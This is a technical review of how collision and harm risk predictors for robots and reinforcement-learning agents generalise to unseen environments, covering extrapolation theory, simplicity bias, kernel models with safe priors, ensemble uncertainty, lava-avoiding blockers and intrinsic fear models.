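A network can extrapolate a linear relation, but it needs more varied data than a linear model does. A linear model needs only enough cases in which no feature is a fixed combination of the others. Xu and colleagues prove that a wide ReLU network recovers the correct linear relation if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one input was constant or when some inputs were always negative. Raw speeds and distances are never negative, so they fail this condition unless the engineer first subtracts typical values. Subtraction does not help when a feature never varies, as with grip in dry buildings.

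The same theorem gives another reason why shortcuts are a problem for flexible models. If camels appear only in deserts in the training photographs, some combinations of animal and background are missing, so the data do not cover every direction. The network's prediction for a camel on grass then depends on how it happens to extrapolate from those photographs.

Rocha and colleagues describe work by Kang and colleagues, who found that networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers, often drift towards a constant on unfamiliar data instead of continuing in a straight line. The constant is close to the single prediction that would have had the lowest average training error, which for a risk predictor is roughly the share of harmful cases in training. If 2% of training actions were harmful, the predictor would tend to score every action in an unfamiliar environment near 2%, and a blocker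 with an ordinary threshold would allow them all. Rocha and colleagues consider this in some respects more dangerous than a runaway prediction, because people are less likely to question a plausible number.

### Putting the curve into the features

A linear head can represent the stopping rule at every speed if the engineer gives it v² instead of v. A logit of 0.25v² − 2d, where d is the distance to the obstacle, is zero exactly when d = v²/8. For an obstacle 6 m ahead at 8 m/s, the logit is 16 − 12 = 4 and the predicted risk is 98%, compared with 12% from the straight-line head described at the start.

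A similar change helps neural networks. Xu and colleagues trained networks to predict how objects move under one another's gravity, then tested them on masses and distances outside the training range. The networks extrapolated poorly when given the raw masses, positions and velocities, but did better when given the gravitational term for each pair of objects, calculated in advance. This input added no information, but the networks then had only a linear relation to learn.

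The model's functional form has to match the physics. When Xu and colleagues replaced ReLU with units that square their input, a two-layer network extrapolated a quadratic function well but a four-layer network did not, because each additional layer produces higher powers. The car's rule may also need a v term alongside v², because a quarter-second delay before braking adds distance in proportion to speed (2 m at 8 m/s).

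Rocha and colleagues argue that a model generalises beyond its training data only when its form is equivalent to the process that produced the data. A blocker does not need to meet that standard, since a boundary that is slightly too cautious at 8 m/s would still prevent crashes. Their two conditions for success are more useful. The model must be able to represent the rule, and the training data must determine which version of the rule is correct. A ReLU network can continue |x| correctly if its training range includes the corner at zero. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but it will not predict the other forty-seven after training on three. Similarly, if the brakes overheat and weaken above 6 m/s, records below 4 m/s contain no sign of it, and the v² model will also fail.

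### Simplicity bias

A model that can represent a rule will not necessarily learn it in training. Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. This process tends to learn the easiest predictive feature first and may never learn the harder ones, which is known as simplicity bias.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. A simple feature needs one cut between the two classes. In their complex features, the classes alternate in bands along the feature's range, so five bands need four cuts. In one test, they gave a network with 2,000 hidden units one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each sufficient to classify every case. Scrambling the simple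 feature after training reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while scrambling all 249 complex ones had no effect. Networks could learn the complex features from the same amount of data if the simple one was absent.

The bias persisted even when it reduced accuracy. Shah and colleagues made the simple feature only 95% accurate and left the complex features 100% accurate. Even after they searched over four training settings, the networks used only the simple feature and were right about 95% of the time on test data. Combining several independently trained networks didn't solve the problem, because they all relied on the same feature. The networks also remained confident when every complex feature contradicted the simple one, so high confidence was not evidence that the features agreed.

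These results may not carry over fully to a predictor with four hand-built features. The synthetic data had 50 inputs by default, and the researchers designed the complex features to be hard to use. They also proved the bias for networks with one hidden layer, but in the proof the simple feature's advantage grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say that researchers relied on artificial datasets because they lacked a general definition of a feature, and they provide one for networks with one hidden layer.

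Whether the bias is a problem depends on which feature is simple. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) points out that the simple feature may also be the best and least biased one. Distance to an obstacle is simple and physically linked to harm, so learning it first is an advantage. In the corridor, the bias is a disadvantage. If 95% of people in the training buildings keep right, a rule based only on the robot's position predicts collisions with 95% accuracy and is simpler than the correct rule, so the network tends to learn it first.

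### How the amount of data changes the result

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a way to predict which feature a network will use. They treat learning as compression, where the best model is the one that gives the shortest total description of itself and the training labels:

total cost = L + N × c

L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training cases, and c is the average number of bits needed to encode each label using the model. A complex model has a large L, so it is worth using only when there are enough cases for the total bits saved on labels to exceed the extra bits needed to describe the model.

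Suppose a shortcut model takes 100 bits plus 0.5 bits per case, while a stable model takes 500 bits plus 0.3 per case. The stable model has the smaller total after 2,000 cases. A third model recognises the training buildings from small details and uses a separate rule in each. If it takes 4,500 bits plus 0.1 per case, it has the smallest total after 20,000 cases. With these invented numbers, the network would rely on the stable feature only between 2,000 and 20,000 cases, and collecting more data from the same buildings would eventually make it less reliable in new ones.

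Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. The label depended on the digit's shape, its colour was an easy shortcut, and a watermark, drawn from a set specific to each environment, was a strong but complicated clue. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to shape in one experiment and from shape to watermark in another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across many versions of the task. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch because each candidate model uses a separate set of features.

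This qualifies the earlier point that more data from the same environments does not remove a shortcut. More data can remove it if the stable rule predicts the training data better than the shortcut but is harder to learn. In the two-feature example, the shortcut predicts better and is just as easy to use, so no amount of training data would make a network stop using it.

### Failures that more capacity leaves in place

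In the two-feature example, a kernel method or a multilayer network with enough data will approximate the same function as the linear head and fail in the same way when x₂ reverses. If the shortcut's relation to the outcome is curved, a flexible model may extract more signal from the shortcut than a linear head could. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) describes earlier work in which larger models relied more on spurious features when these carried more signal than the intended ones.

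Missing variables limit how well any model can predict. In the wet-floor example, the same speed and distance are safe on a dry floor but not on a wet one. If half the floors are wet and the model has no information about which ones, the best possible prediction is a 50% risk on both. A network may seem to do better if another feature identifies the building the car is in, because it can learn which buildings have wet floors, but this doesn't help in buildings that weren't in the training data.

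When a model can recognise individual buildings, the engineer can also miss that it relies on a shortcut. If nine buildings follow one pattern and a tenth reverses it, a single linear model trained on all ten does badly in the tenth, so the engineer can see that something is wrong. A flexible model that can tell the buildings apart may have low training error in all ten, and then only a test on an eleventh building could reveal the problem.

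Invariant risk minimization is meant to stop a predictor from relying on shortcuts, and in the linear case it does so given enough suitably varied training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this guarantee fails when the representation can be non-linear, unless the training environments nearly cover the range of possible ones, in which case ordinary training should work about as well.

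Their proof constructs a predictor that appears invariant but is not. For each training environment, it places two balls around the typical values of the environmental features, one for harmful cases and one for harmless cases. Inside the balls, the predictor uses only the stable features. Outside them, it uses all the features, as an ordinarily trained predictor would. Almost all training cases fall inside, so the invariance penalty is close to zero. In a new environment with sufficiently different typical values, almost all cases fall outside. If the relationship between the environmental features and harm is also strongly reversed there, the predictor is wrong on at least about 97.5% of cases, apart from a small correction. Each additional training environment rules out some false solutions in the linear case, but here the same construction still works with two more balls.

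The theorem is most worrying when there are many environmental features. For one choice of ball size, the share of training cases outside the balls is at most e^(−d/8), where d is the number of these features. With 100 features, that is about 4 in a million, too few to notice in most datasets. With three, the bound is 69%, so it no longer guarantees that the false predictor would look invariant. Larger balls would reduce the share, but the predictor would then fail only in buildings further from the training ones. The theorem also doesn't show that gradient descent would find such a predictor, only that one exists, and simplicity bias may make such a contrived rule unlikely.

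Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, some rules are easy to compute, but no efficient classifier, linear or not, can learn from examples to predict their outputs better than by guessing.

### Why safe control may be harder to generalise

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) study the system that chooses the actions. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, they argue that safe behaviour is harder to extend to new tasks than unsafe behaviour because it depends on the task in a more complicated way. For example, if a drone is flying to a target behind a pillar and the target moves a few centimetres, the direct route hardly changes, but the shortest safe route may switch from the left of the pillar to the right. A network trained on a few targets can only estimate where the switch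 happens.

They make this precise with the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a function's output per unit change in its input. A function with a high Lipschitz constant can change sharply between two training examples, which makes it harder to learn from few examples. Their theorem is about controllers for a linear system, where the task specifies how heavily to penalize each kind of deviation. The unsafe controller performs best when disturbances are random, and the safe controller performs best against the worst disturbances of a limited total size. Under certain technical conditions, the Lipschitz constant of the function from tasks to safe controllers can be arbitrarily larger than that of the function from tasks to unsafe ones.

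Slutzky and colleagues also trained agents to imitate safe and unsafe teachers in three settings: a linear system like the one in the theorem, a simulated quadcopter, and a language model doing customer-relations work. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. They compared the agent's actions with the teacher's, which does not directly measure accidents, because an agent can depart from a safe teacher and still avoid harm.

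The result applies less directly to a separate risk predictor. Whether a car can stop before a wall depends on its speed, distance and grip, not on where it is trying to go. A predictor that uses only those features doesn't need to learn how safe actions depend on the task, but it still has to work at speeds and on floors missing from its training data.

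## Robot experiments: a kernel model of collision risk outside its training buildings

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology group that built the radio-controlled car used a linear model before it used a kernel method. In *High-Speed Autonomous Navigation of Unknown Environments using Learned Probabilities of Collision*, Richter, Ware and Roy (2014) fitted a logistic regression to five hand-built features: the distance to the nearest obstacle, the distance to the nearest frontier (the edge of the area the car has mapped so far), the car's speed towards each, and its overall speed. They trained it on 5,125 cases from 250 simulated drives on one map, then tested the planner on that map and three others. They compared it with a cautious planner that always kept enough mapped free space ahead to stop.

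| Map | Linear head: reached goal | Linear head: average time | Cautious planner: reached goal | Cautious planner: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training map | 100% | 9.1 s | 100% | 14.9 s |
| Test map 1 | 94% | 13.7 s | 96% | 18.6 s |
| Test map 2 | 100% | 6.8 s | 100% | 8.4 s |
| Test map 3 | 100% | 7.9 s | 92% | 10.0 s |

Each percentage comes from 50 runs. The cautious planner sometimes failed because the simulation made every planner keep moving forward, even in tight spaces.

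So a linear risk predictor can work in new environments. On the first test map, the planner using it reached the goal in 47 runs and the cautious planner in 48, and it was faster than the cautious planner on every map. But all four maps used the same simulated car and sensor. The test also measured the whole planner, which can succeed with badly calibrated probabilities as long as they keep it away from dangerous actions.

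When Richter and colleagues repeated the training with four versions of the car that had different acceleration and turning limits, the learned weights differed significantly. The same distance and speed carry a higher risk for a car that turns slowly, so using the predictor on another vehicle would involve concept shift.

### Weighted counts of past collisions

A year later, Richter and colleagues switched to a kernel method and the four features described at the start (clearance, open range, free path and final speed). In the 2014 paper, they had labeled the cases leading up to a crash as collisions, so the labels depended partly on how recklessly the simulated car drove. In the 2015 paper, they labeled a case as a collision only if a search found no way to avoid one, so the labels depended on the car's motion and the map instead. The training sets had about 50,000 cases.

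Because the method assumes that these features determine the risk in every building, it can reuse cases from one building in another. The assumption also implies that a building with different risks has different feature values, which the model can detect. The estimated collision probability for an action with features φ is:

p(φ) = (α + Σᵢ kᵢyᵢ) / (α + β + Σᵢ kᵢ)

The weight kᵢ is the kernel similarity between the action and training case i, which in this version reaches exactly 0 beyond a certain distance. The label yᵢ is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Each training case counts as a fraction of a case, so Σkᵢyᵢ is a weighted count of collisions and Σkᵢ is the effective number of nearby data points. This effective number was usually 100 or more when the test environment resembled the training map, and far below 1 when the environment was fundamentally different, such as a forest after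 training in an office building.

The prior pseudo-counts α and β act like α imaginary past cases that ended in collision and β that didn't. Richter and colleagues fixed their sum at 5 and let their ratio depend on the features. The prior collision probability, α/(α + β), was 0 if the free path was long enough for the car to stop and above 0 otherwise.

Suppose the prior probability of collision is 80% (the paper doesn't give a value) for actions after which the car could not stop within the free space it can see. Then α is 4 and β is 1 for such an action. In a familiar hallway with 100 effective points, 5 of them collisions, the estimate is (4 + 5)/(5 + 100), or 8.6%. In a forest with 0.1 effective points and no collisions, it is 4/(5 + 0.1), or 78%.

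| Place | Effective points | Weight of the prior | Estimate without the prior | Estimate with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar hallway | 100 | 5% | 5% | 8.6% |
| Forest | 0.1 | 98% | 0.5% | 78% |

The third column gives the prior's share of all the points, real and imaginary. The estimates without a prior use Richter and colleagues' setting of 0.0005 for both α and β, which avoids dividing by zero. In the forest, a tenth of a data point then determines nearly the whole estimate. If the effective number of data points falls to exactly zero, the estimate without a prior is 50% for every action.

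Richter and colleagues also considered a Gaussian process, but expected it to be too slow on the car because classifying with one requires approximate calculations. The estimator they used needs only two weighted sums.

### From hallways into a forest

The first test used 25 randomly generated hallway maps. The training data came from a separate hallway made by the same generator, so the test maps were new layouts of a familiar type of environment. At low collision penalties, the planner crashed in every run. At a penalty of 0.25, it drove about 80% faster than a planner that always kept an emergency stop available. At higher penalties, it reached the goal every time.

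The learned planner was faster because it drove into space the car could not yet see. Approaching a blind corner, the planner that was always able to stop slowed from 4 m/s to 1 m/s, while the learned planner took the turn at 6 m/s. At the 0.25 penalty, the learned planner's stopping distance exceeded the free space it could see by an average of 5.75 m. Removing the prior made little difference because there was plenty of relevant data.

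The second test used 25 maps that joined hallways to forests, but the training data came only from hallways. The car reached the goal on all 25 maps with the prior and on three (12%) without it. In the forest, the effective number of data points fell almost to zero, and the car without a prior accelerated to full speed and hit a tree.

A default risk of 50% gives the planner no reason to slow down, because it adds the same collision cost to every action and the fastest action still has the lowest total cost. Its AUC is 0.5 because it doesn't rank risky actions above safe ones. A useful default has to assign more risk to some actions than to others, as the stopping rule does.

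The 25 successes are enough to show that the prior helped, but too few to establish a very low crash rate. A true crash rate of up to about 11% would be consistent with them at 95% confidence.

Richter and colleagues also tested the planner on a real car, again with training data from simulated hallways. On a narrow route through a laboratory with several sharp turns, the car reached its goal in 11.5 seconds, compared with 23.7 seconds for the always-able-to-stop planner. Another run went through a university building with straight hallways and large open areas. The effective number of points was about 100 in the hallways and zero in the open areas, where the car relied on the prior and drove safely. These runs show that the density measure works with real sensor data, but the paper reports individual runs rather than a crash rate.

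### What the kernel and the prior contributed

In the forest, the kernel model's training data were useless, and the safe behaviour came from a stopping rule that the researchers wrote by hand as the model's prior. When this rule dominated, the planner behaved much like the cautious planner it was meant to outperform. The kernel measured how much relevant data there was, and the system gave the stopping rule more weight when there was little.

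An engineer could combine the same safeguard with a linear head by storing the training cases, computing the effective number of points separately, and switching to the stopping rule when that number is low. The 2015 experiments did not test this combination and included no linear model. Comparing the 2014 and 2015 results can't isolate the effect of the model, because the features, labels and maps also changed. The forest result is therefore evidence for detecting unfamiliar cases and having a safe default, but it does not show that a kernel method transfers better than a linear head.

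The safeguard also depends on unfamiliar risks having unfamiliar feature values. In a building whose hallways look like the training ones, but where half the blind corners hide a closed fire door, all four features would have their usual values before the turn. The effective number of points would stay near 100, the prior would keep only 5% of the weight, and the model would still predict a risk of 8.6% when the true risk may be close to 50%. The planner was 80% faster because hallways in its training data usually continued around the corner, and relying on that pattern here would make it crash. A wet floor causes a different problem, because the stopping rule relies on the brakes working normally.

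Adding features could reveal such differences, but it also makes the data sparser. Suppose 50,000 cases are spread evenly and the kernel counts only those inside a window spanning a fifth of each feature's range. The window would contain about 80 cases with four features, but only 0.005 on average with ten, so nearly every action would look unfamiliar and the car would have to drive cautiously everywhere. Real data are not spread evenly, which helps, but comparing cases this way is still impractical for images with thousands of pixels.

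### Measuring unfamiliarity in images

Richter and colleagues named hand-coded features as a main limitation of their method. In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) instead used camera images and a neural network. Because the network did not count nearby training cases, they added an autoencoder, a second network trained to compress and reconstruct images. A large reconstruction error suggests that an image is unlike the training images, so the robot returns to a safe default behaviour. In familiar types of environment, the robot drove 50% faster than the safe baseline.

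This design separates the risk predictor from the measure of unfamiliarity and lets the robot safely collect data in new places and learn from it. According to Richter's thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning* (2017), the robot can start with no training and become familiar with more types of environment as it labels its own experience. A closed door behind a blind corner would still be a problem, because the image before the turn would look normal.

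*Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (2020) takes a similar approach outdoors. According to the paper, classifiers that label terrain as passable or impassable are accurate in the domain they were trained on but often overconfident elsewhere. It proposes anomaly detection as the solution.

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, used disagreement between networks to measure unfamiliarity. Their collision predictor was a small multilayer network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. It took a low-resolution camera image and a planned sequence of actions as input. They trained several copies, each on a different random resample of the data, and also switched off random units each time a copy made a prediction. The copies should agree where there are many training cases and disagree where there are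 few. The risk estimate adds this disagreement to the average logit:

p = σ(mean logit + λ × standard deviation of the logits)

With a mean logit of −3 and no adjustment, the predicted risk is 4.7%. If λ is 2, a standard deviation of 0.5 raises the risk to 12%, and a standard deviation of 2.5 raises it to 88%. The planner then multiplies the risk by the square of the speed, so a robot in an unfamiliar situation slows down.

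In simulation, this made the robot crash at lower speeds during training. To check whether the robot was just more cautious everywhere, Kahn and colleagues replaced the disagreement term with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety, and a constant of 100 improved it only by making the robot much slower. The disagreement therefore carried useful information about particular situations.

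The results on real robots were more modest. A quadrotor crashed less often during training but did not fly as fast as intended. A small car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s, based on two complete experiments with each method. After training, the car avoided collisions in almost 70% of runs whether or not it used the uncertainty term. Each robot was tested in the environment where it had trained, so none of these results measures performance in a new one.

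It is unclear whether disagreement between copies of a network would work as well in a building unlike any in the training data. Kahn and colleagues argue that the copies are likely to disagree in novel environments, whereas a single network may score an unsafe environment as safe. Richter and Roy doubt that such methods give accurate uncertainty estimates for inputs very different from the training data. Results from Shah and colleagues support this doubt, because their independently trained networks all relied on the same simple feature and so could agree on a wrong prediction. The effective number of points in Richter's kernel model depends on the features the engineer chose and the width of the kernel, but not on what copies of a network learned.

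### Robot risk predictors in 2025 and 2026

Some recent systems predict a physical quantity instead of a yes-or-no outcome. *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* predicts a distribution over the robot's clearance, which is how close it will come to an obstacle. Clearance labels are easier to obtain than collision labels because researchers can calculate them for routes the robot never took. The system keeps the collision model fixed while it trains the controller. Otherwise, training could reduce the predicted risk by changing the collision model instead of making the robot drive more safely.

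*Uncertainty-Aware Non-Prehensile Manipulation with Mobile Manipulators under Object-Induced Occlusion* (2026) separates risk from uncertainty. Its network predicts a range of possible collision outcomes. The average is the risk, which makes the robot avoid the obstacle, and the variance is the uncertainty, which makes it look for a better view. The variance is useful when an object blocks the camera, but it is less reliable as a warning that the whole environment is new. This is because a network trained to output its own variance is not guaranteed to give a high variance for unfamiliar inputs, as Kahn and colleagues point out.

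Measured geometry appears to be a more consistent warning signal than a robot controller's own outputs. In the navigation benchmark *Successful but Unsafe*, the controllers' signals varied in strength and even direction between agents. A signal based on depth measurements had an AUC between 0.759 and 0.832 on one of the benchmark's datasets. The agents' movement history had a higher AUC, between 0.862 and 0.981, but predicting the first contact still required geometry. Movement history did well mainly because an agent that has just hit something will usually hit it again if it repeats the same move.

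Other researchers train small predictors on the internal activations of large pretrained vision-language-action models, which convert camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *SAFE* (2025) limits its failure detectors to one or two layers to avoid overfitting and help them work on new tasks. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses a single recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next, followed by small multilayer heads.

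*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a risk predictor for robot arms on images, joint positions and proposed actions. It estimates how likely a hazard is, and how soon, for both the arm and the objects it handles. A second network uses these estimates to choose whether to continue, save the current position as a safe point, or return to an earlier one. In simulation with one base controller, the share of runs with an arm hazard fell from 20.8% to 5.2%, and the share with an object hazard from 30.2% to 6.8%, while task success stayed at about 59%. In the same comparison, a version of SAFE that backtracked after a warning had slightly fewer arm hazards (4.4%) but more object hazards (9.9%), because its scores often rose only after the arm had dropped something.

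Giving the SafeLoop predictor one image frame instead of three raised the rate of arm hazards from 5.2% to 16.1%. A single frame doesn't show how quickly the arm is approaching an obstacle, so the predictor lacks an important variable.

Lou and colleagues then moved the system to a real robot, where hazards fell by about 78% on average across three tasks with 25 runs each. They first fine-tuned the risk predictor on labelled real-world images but left the decider unchanged. The decider transferred more easily because its inputs were joint positions, risk estimates and a few status values rather than the unfamiliar images.

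## Simulated worlds: neural danger classifiers in unseen levels

In a simulator, researchers can generate hundreds of environments with the same rules and hold some back for testing, which is hardly possible with real buildings. Simulation is therefore well suited to comparing linear, kernel and multilayer models, but existing studies cover only parts of that comparison. *Learning to Navigate by Growing Deep Networks* (2017) compared two deep networks with a model labelled LR, presumably logistic regression, by counting collisions in simulation, and LR did worst. However, it included no kernel model, averaged only two runs per model, and counted collisions while the models were still learning.

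### Highway risk from hand-built features

A study of highway driving uses the most similar features. In *Real-time Prediction of Intermediate-Horizon Automotive Collision Risk*, Wulfe, Hartong-Redden and colleagues (2018) estimated the probability that a car would be in a collision 10 to 20 seconds later. Their features included the car's speed and lane position, the distance to nearby vehicles, and measures of how each driver behaves. All their predictors were neural networks with two to six hidden layers.

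Collisions are too rare in real traffic to supply many training cases, so Wulfe and colleagues simulated dangerous scenes and added them to the training data. They tested this on recordings from US Highway 101. The recordings contained no collisions, so the networks predicted whether a car would come within three seconds of one, which happened in about 5% of cases. The simulated data helped when the highway data included few risky cases. When it included more, a network trained only on the highway data did best.

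Some of the networks also used adversarial training. A second network was trained to predict from the first one's internal features whether a case was simulated or real, and the first was trained to prevent this. This pushes the features towards the same distribution in both environments, which can discard stable features, as Arjovsky's example showed. In a test with two simulated environments, adversarial training helped when risky cases were scarce, but ordinary training on the combined data did better overall when there were more of them.

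These results show that simulation can supplement local data. They don't measure transfer to a held-out environment, because the training data came partly from the same stretch of highway as the test data. Wulfe and colleagues also kept each network's best validation score from its training run, which makes the results look better than they would on fresh data.

The study also found that driver behaviour matters more the further ahead a model predicts. A simulator can provide exact values for how aggressive or attentive each driver is, but on a real road these must be inferred. A predictor without this information is subject to concept shift between roads with different drivers.

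### Lava in a five-by-five grid

Kenton and colleagues did hold out whole environments from training. Their first world was a 5 × 5 grid containing an agent, a goal and one lava cell. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, entering the lava earned a reward of −1, and an episode ended after 50 steps if neither happened. They treated running out of time as a harmless failure and entering the lava as a catastrophe. In one version, the agent received an image of the whole map, while in the other it uncovered the map through a 3 × 3 window as it moved. The training and test levels came from the same generator and followed the same rules.

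The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each possible action and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even after training on 1,000 levels, it entered the lava in some unseen ones. Kenton and colleagues give the rates only in graphs.

They then added the blocker described at the start, a separate network with three hidden layers. It learned from every state and action stored during the agent's training, each labelled by whether the action led straight into the lava. In another version, they trained nine DQNs independently and averaged their estimates, so that one network's error could not determine the action alone. Both changes reduced catastrophes, even with very few training levels.

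A multilayer network has an advantage over a linear head in this task only because the input is an image. Moving left is fatal only when there is lava in the cell to the agent's left, and a linear head on the pixels can't represent this interaction, just as it couldn't in the corridor. Given one hand-built feature, whether the cell the agent would enter contains lava, a linear head could block every fatal move in every level.

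Capacity alone didn't make the DQN safe. It probably learned values for whole images, in which the goal and walls also vary, without fully separating the danger from the rest. A shortage of examples probably doesn't fully explain its failures. The lava has at most 25 possible positions, so 1,000 levels would put it in each one about 40 times if the generator chooses evenly.

### The price of blocking

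With more than 100 training levels, the agent with a blocker solved fewer unseen levels than the agent without one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the blocker rejected too many harmless actions. OATML, the Oxford research group that ran the study, wrote in a blog post that the modifications didn't reduce the share of levels solved, but the paper's more detailed account contradicts this for the blocker.

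A small error rate is enough to cause this problem. Suppose the route to the goal takes eight steps and the blocker wrongly rejects 2% of safe actions, independently. About 15% of routes would then contain at least one rejected step. The agent would try its next-best action, but this might bring it back to the same cell, where the blocker would repeat its mistake.

The blocker's benefit depends on how often the agent would otherwise enter the lava. If that happened in 20% of levels, interfering with 15% of routes could be worthwhile. If more training levels reduced the catastrophe rate to 3%, the blocker would have much less harm to prevent but might raise just as many false alarms. Kenton and colleagues argue that avoiding catastrophes matters much more in real use than solving most levels. That is reasonable when stopping is safe, as it is in the grid, but a car that stops on a motorway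 can cause a crash.

### Delayed harm in CoinRun

The second test used CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. Kenton and colleagues simplified it so that lava was the only danger between the agent and a coin at the far end. They trained groups of five agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method that directly adjusts the probability of each action. Each group chose actions by majority vote or by averaging the agents' preferences. Neither method significantly reduced catastrophes in unseen levels, although there was a slight improvement with 10 training levels.

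In the grid, the fatal action comes exactly one step before the lava. In CoinRun, an agent can jump about five steps before it lands in lava, and it can't change its landing point in mid-air. OATML suspects that combining agents breaks up their plans. One agent might take a long run-up and jump late, while another might jump early. Either plan could clear the gap, but a mixture could fall short.

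Delay also causes a problem for blockers, which Kenton and colleagues tested only in the grid. Labeling the last action before the lava would mark a mid-air action, when the agent's choice no longer mattered. To be useful, the label has to be on the jump. The predictor must then use the agent's speed and the width of the gap to predict where it will land, a more complicated rule than checking the next cell.

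The five agents were more useful as a warning system. Each PPO agent estimates the future reward from its current state, known as the state's value. Kenton and colleagues combined these estimates into a warning score:

U = αμ + βσ

Here μ is the mean of the five values, σ is their standard deviation, which measures how much the agents disagree, and α and β are the weights on μ and σ. The researchers ran one episode in each of 1,000 unseen levels and tested how well U predicted a fall into lava within a given number of steps.

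With 10 training levels and a one-step window, combining the mean with disagreement predicted catastrophes better than using the mean alone. Adding disagreement helped less with a 10-step window or more training levels. For every score, catastrophes were much easier to predict one step ahead than ten.

A high AUC for imminent harm doesn't show that a warning would come early enough to prevent it. Kenton and colleagues wanted the warning to prompt a call to a human, but one step before the lava the agent is already falling. A ten-step warning could arrive before the jump, when someone could still help, but the predictions were less reliable that far ahead.

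*Leveraging weights signals* (2025) still treats transfer as an open problem, noting that agents often fail to carry their performance over to unseen but similar environments. It trained a predictor to estimate from an agent's network weights how well the agent would generalise, again using CoinRun and a set of grid worlds.

### Intrinsic fear

A danger predictor can also influence an agent during training. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) used one to stop DQNs from forgetting dangers. A DQN usually learns from a store of recent experience. Once it has learned to avoid a catastrophe, examples of it disappear from the store, and the agent can drift back towards it.

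Their solution was a second network, the fear model F, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. The DQN then learns from this target:

y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The first two terms are the immediate reward r and the best estimated future reward from the next state s′. The last term penalizes entering a state that the fear model scores as dangerous, and λ sets the size of the penalty. After each catastrophe, the algorithm adds the states within the fear radius to a permanent danger store and the episode's earlier states to a safe store. The fear model trains on equal numbers of states from the two stores.

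Equal sampling prevents the model from ignoring rare dangers, but it inflates the scores. If only 1% of the states an agent visits are dangerous, a score of 50% corresponds to a true risk of about 1%. An engineer who reused the fear model as a blocker would have to correct for this before choosing a threshold.

The fear radius had to match how quickly danger develops. In Cart-Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Lipton and colleagues first tried a short radius. In the bad runs, the fear model raised its danger score only in the last five moves before a failure, too late to save the pole, so they used a radius of 20 instead. In a simpler game, where the reward rises as the agent climbs a hill but going over the edge is fatal, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs, while ordinary DQNs kept dying periodically. In the Atari game Seaquest, the fear model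 raised the game score but left the catastrophe rate about the same.

In all these tests, the agents and fear models stayed in their training environments, so the paper provides no evidence about unseen ones. Its main guarantee also offers little help there. Lipton and colleagues prove that an accurate fear model reduces the best achievable average reward by at most λε, where ε is the probability that the best strategy visits a state in the danger zone. In a new level whose only route to the goal runs beside the lava, ε could be close to 1, and the guarantee would then allow a loss of nearly λ.

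Later tests also used only familiar environments. *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (2021) adapted intrinsic fear to robot tasks such as turning a pen in a simulated hand. Treating every state shortly before a failure as dangerous made the agent too cautious, because it could still recover from some of those states.

In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) trained a fear model on only 38 short image sequences of dangerous behaviour and 38 of harmless behaviour. They tested it in one simulated world, where leaving a sidewalk ends the episode, and penalised the agent only when the fear score passed a threshold.

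| Fear threshold | Average episode length (maximum 150 steps) | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fear model | 115 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 129 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 135 | 0.000 |
| 0.95 | 108 | 0.001 |

The agent survived longer at the two lower thresholds, but it almost never reached the goal at any threshold. By comparison, an earlier method that started from a known good strategy earned 0.769.

### Moving a safety model to another task

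Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, transferred a learned safety model to a different task. Their model predicts how many steps remain before the agent reaches an unsafe state. It assigns a probability to each range of steps, so it can distinguish danger in the next few steps from danger later. The agent receives these probabilities as extra inputs and learns how to use them, and nothing blocks its actions.

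Adding this model to a standard training method raised the average return from 6.25 to 11.63 in a task where a simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe regions. The cost of unsafe events during training fell only from 1.61 to 1.49 per 100 steps. The main benefit was that the agent learned the task better without taking more risks.

For the transfer test, Mani and colleagues trained the safety model on a harder task, in which the robot had to press buttons in the right order. Pressing the wrong button counted as unsafe, and there were also fixed hazards and moving objects. They then used the model in the goal-reaching task in three ways:

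| Safety model in the new task | Result |
|---|---|
| Transferred and frozen | Faster learning than with no safety model, but lower final performance than a safety model trained on the new task |
| Transferred and trained further | Final performance similar to a model trained on the new task, and the agent met the safety limit sooner |
| Trained on the new task from the start | High final performance, but the agent took longer to meet the safety limit |

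The frozen model fell short because unsafe states were distributed differently in the two tasks. It still contained useful information, probably because hazards appear in both. An engineer could therefore use an old safety model as a starting point if they can safely collect experience in the new environment.

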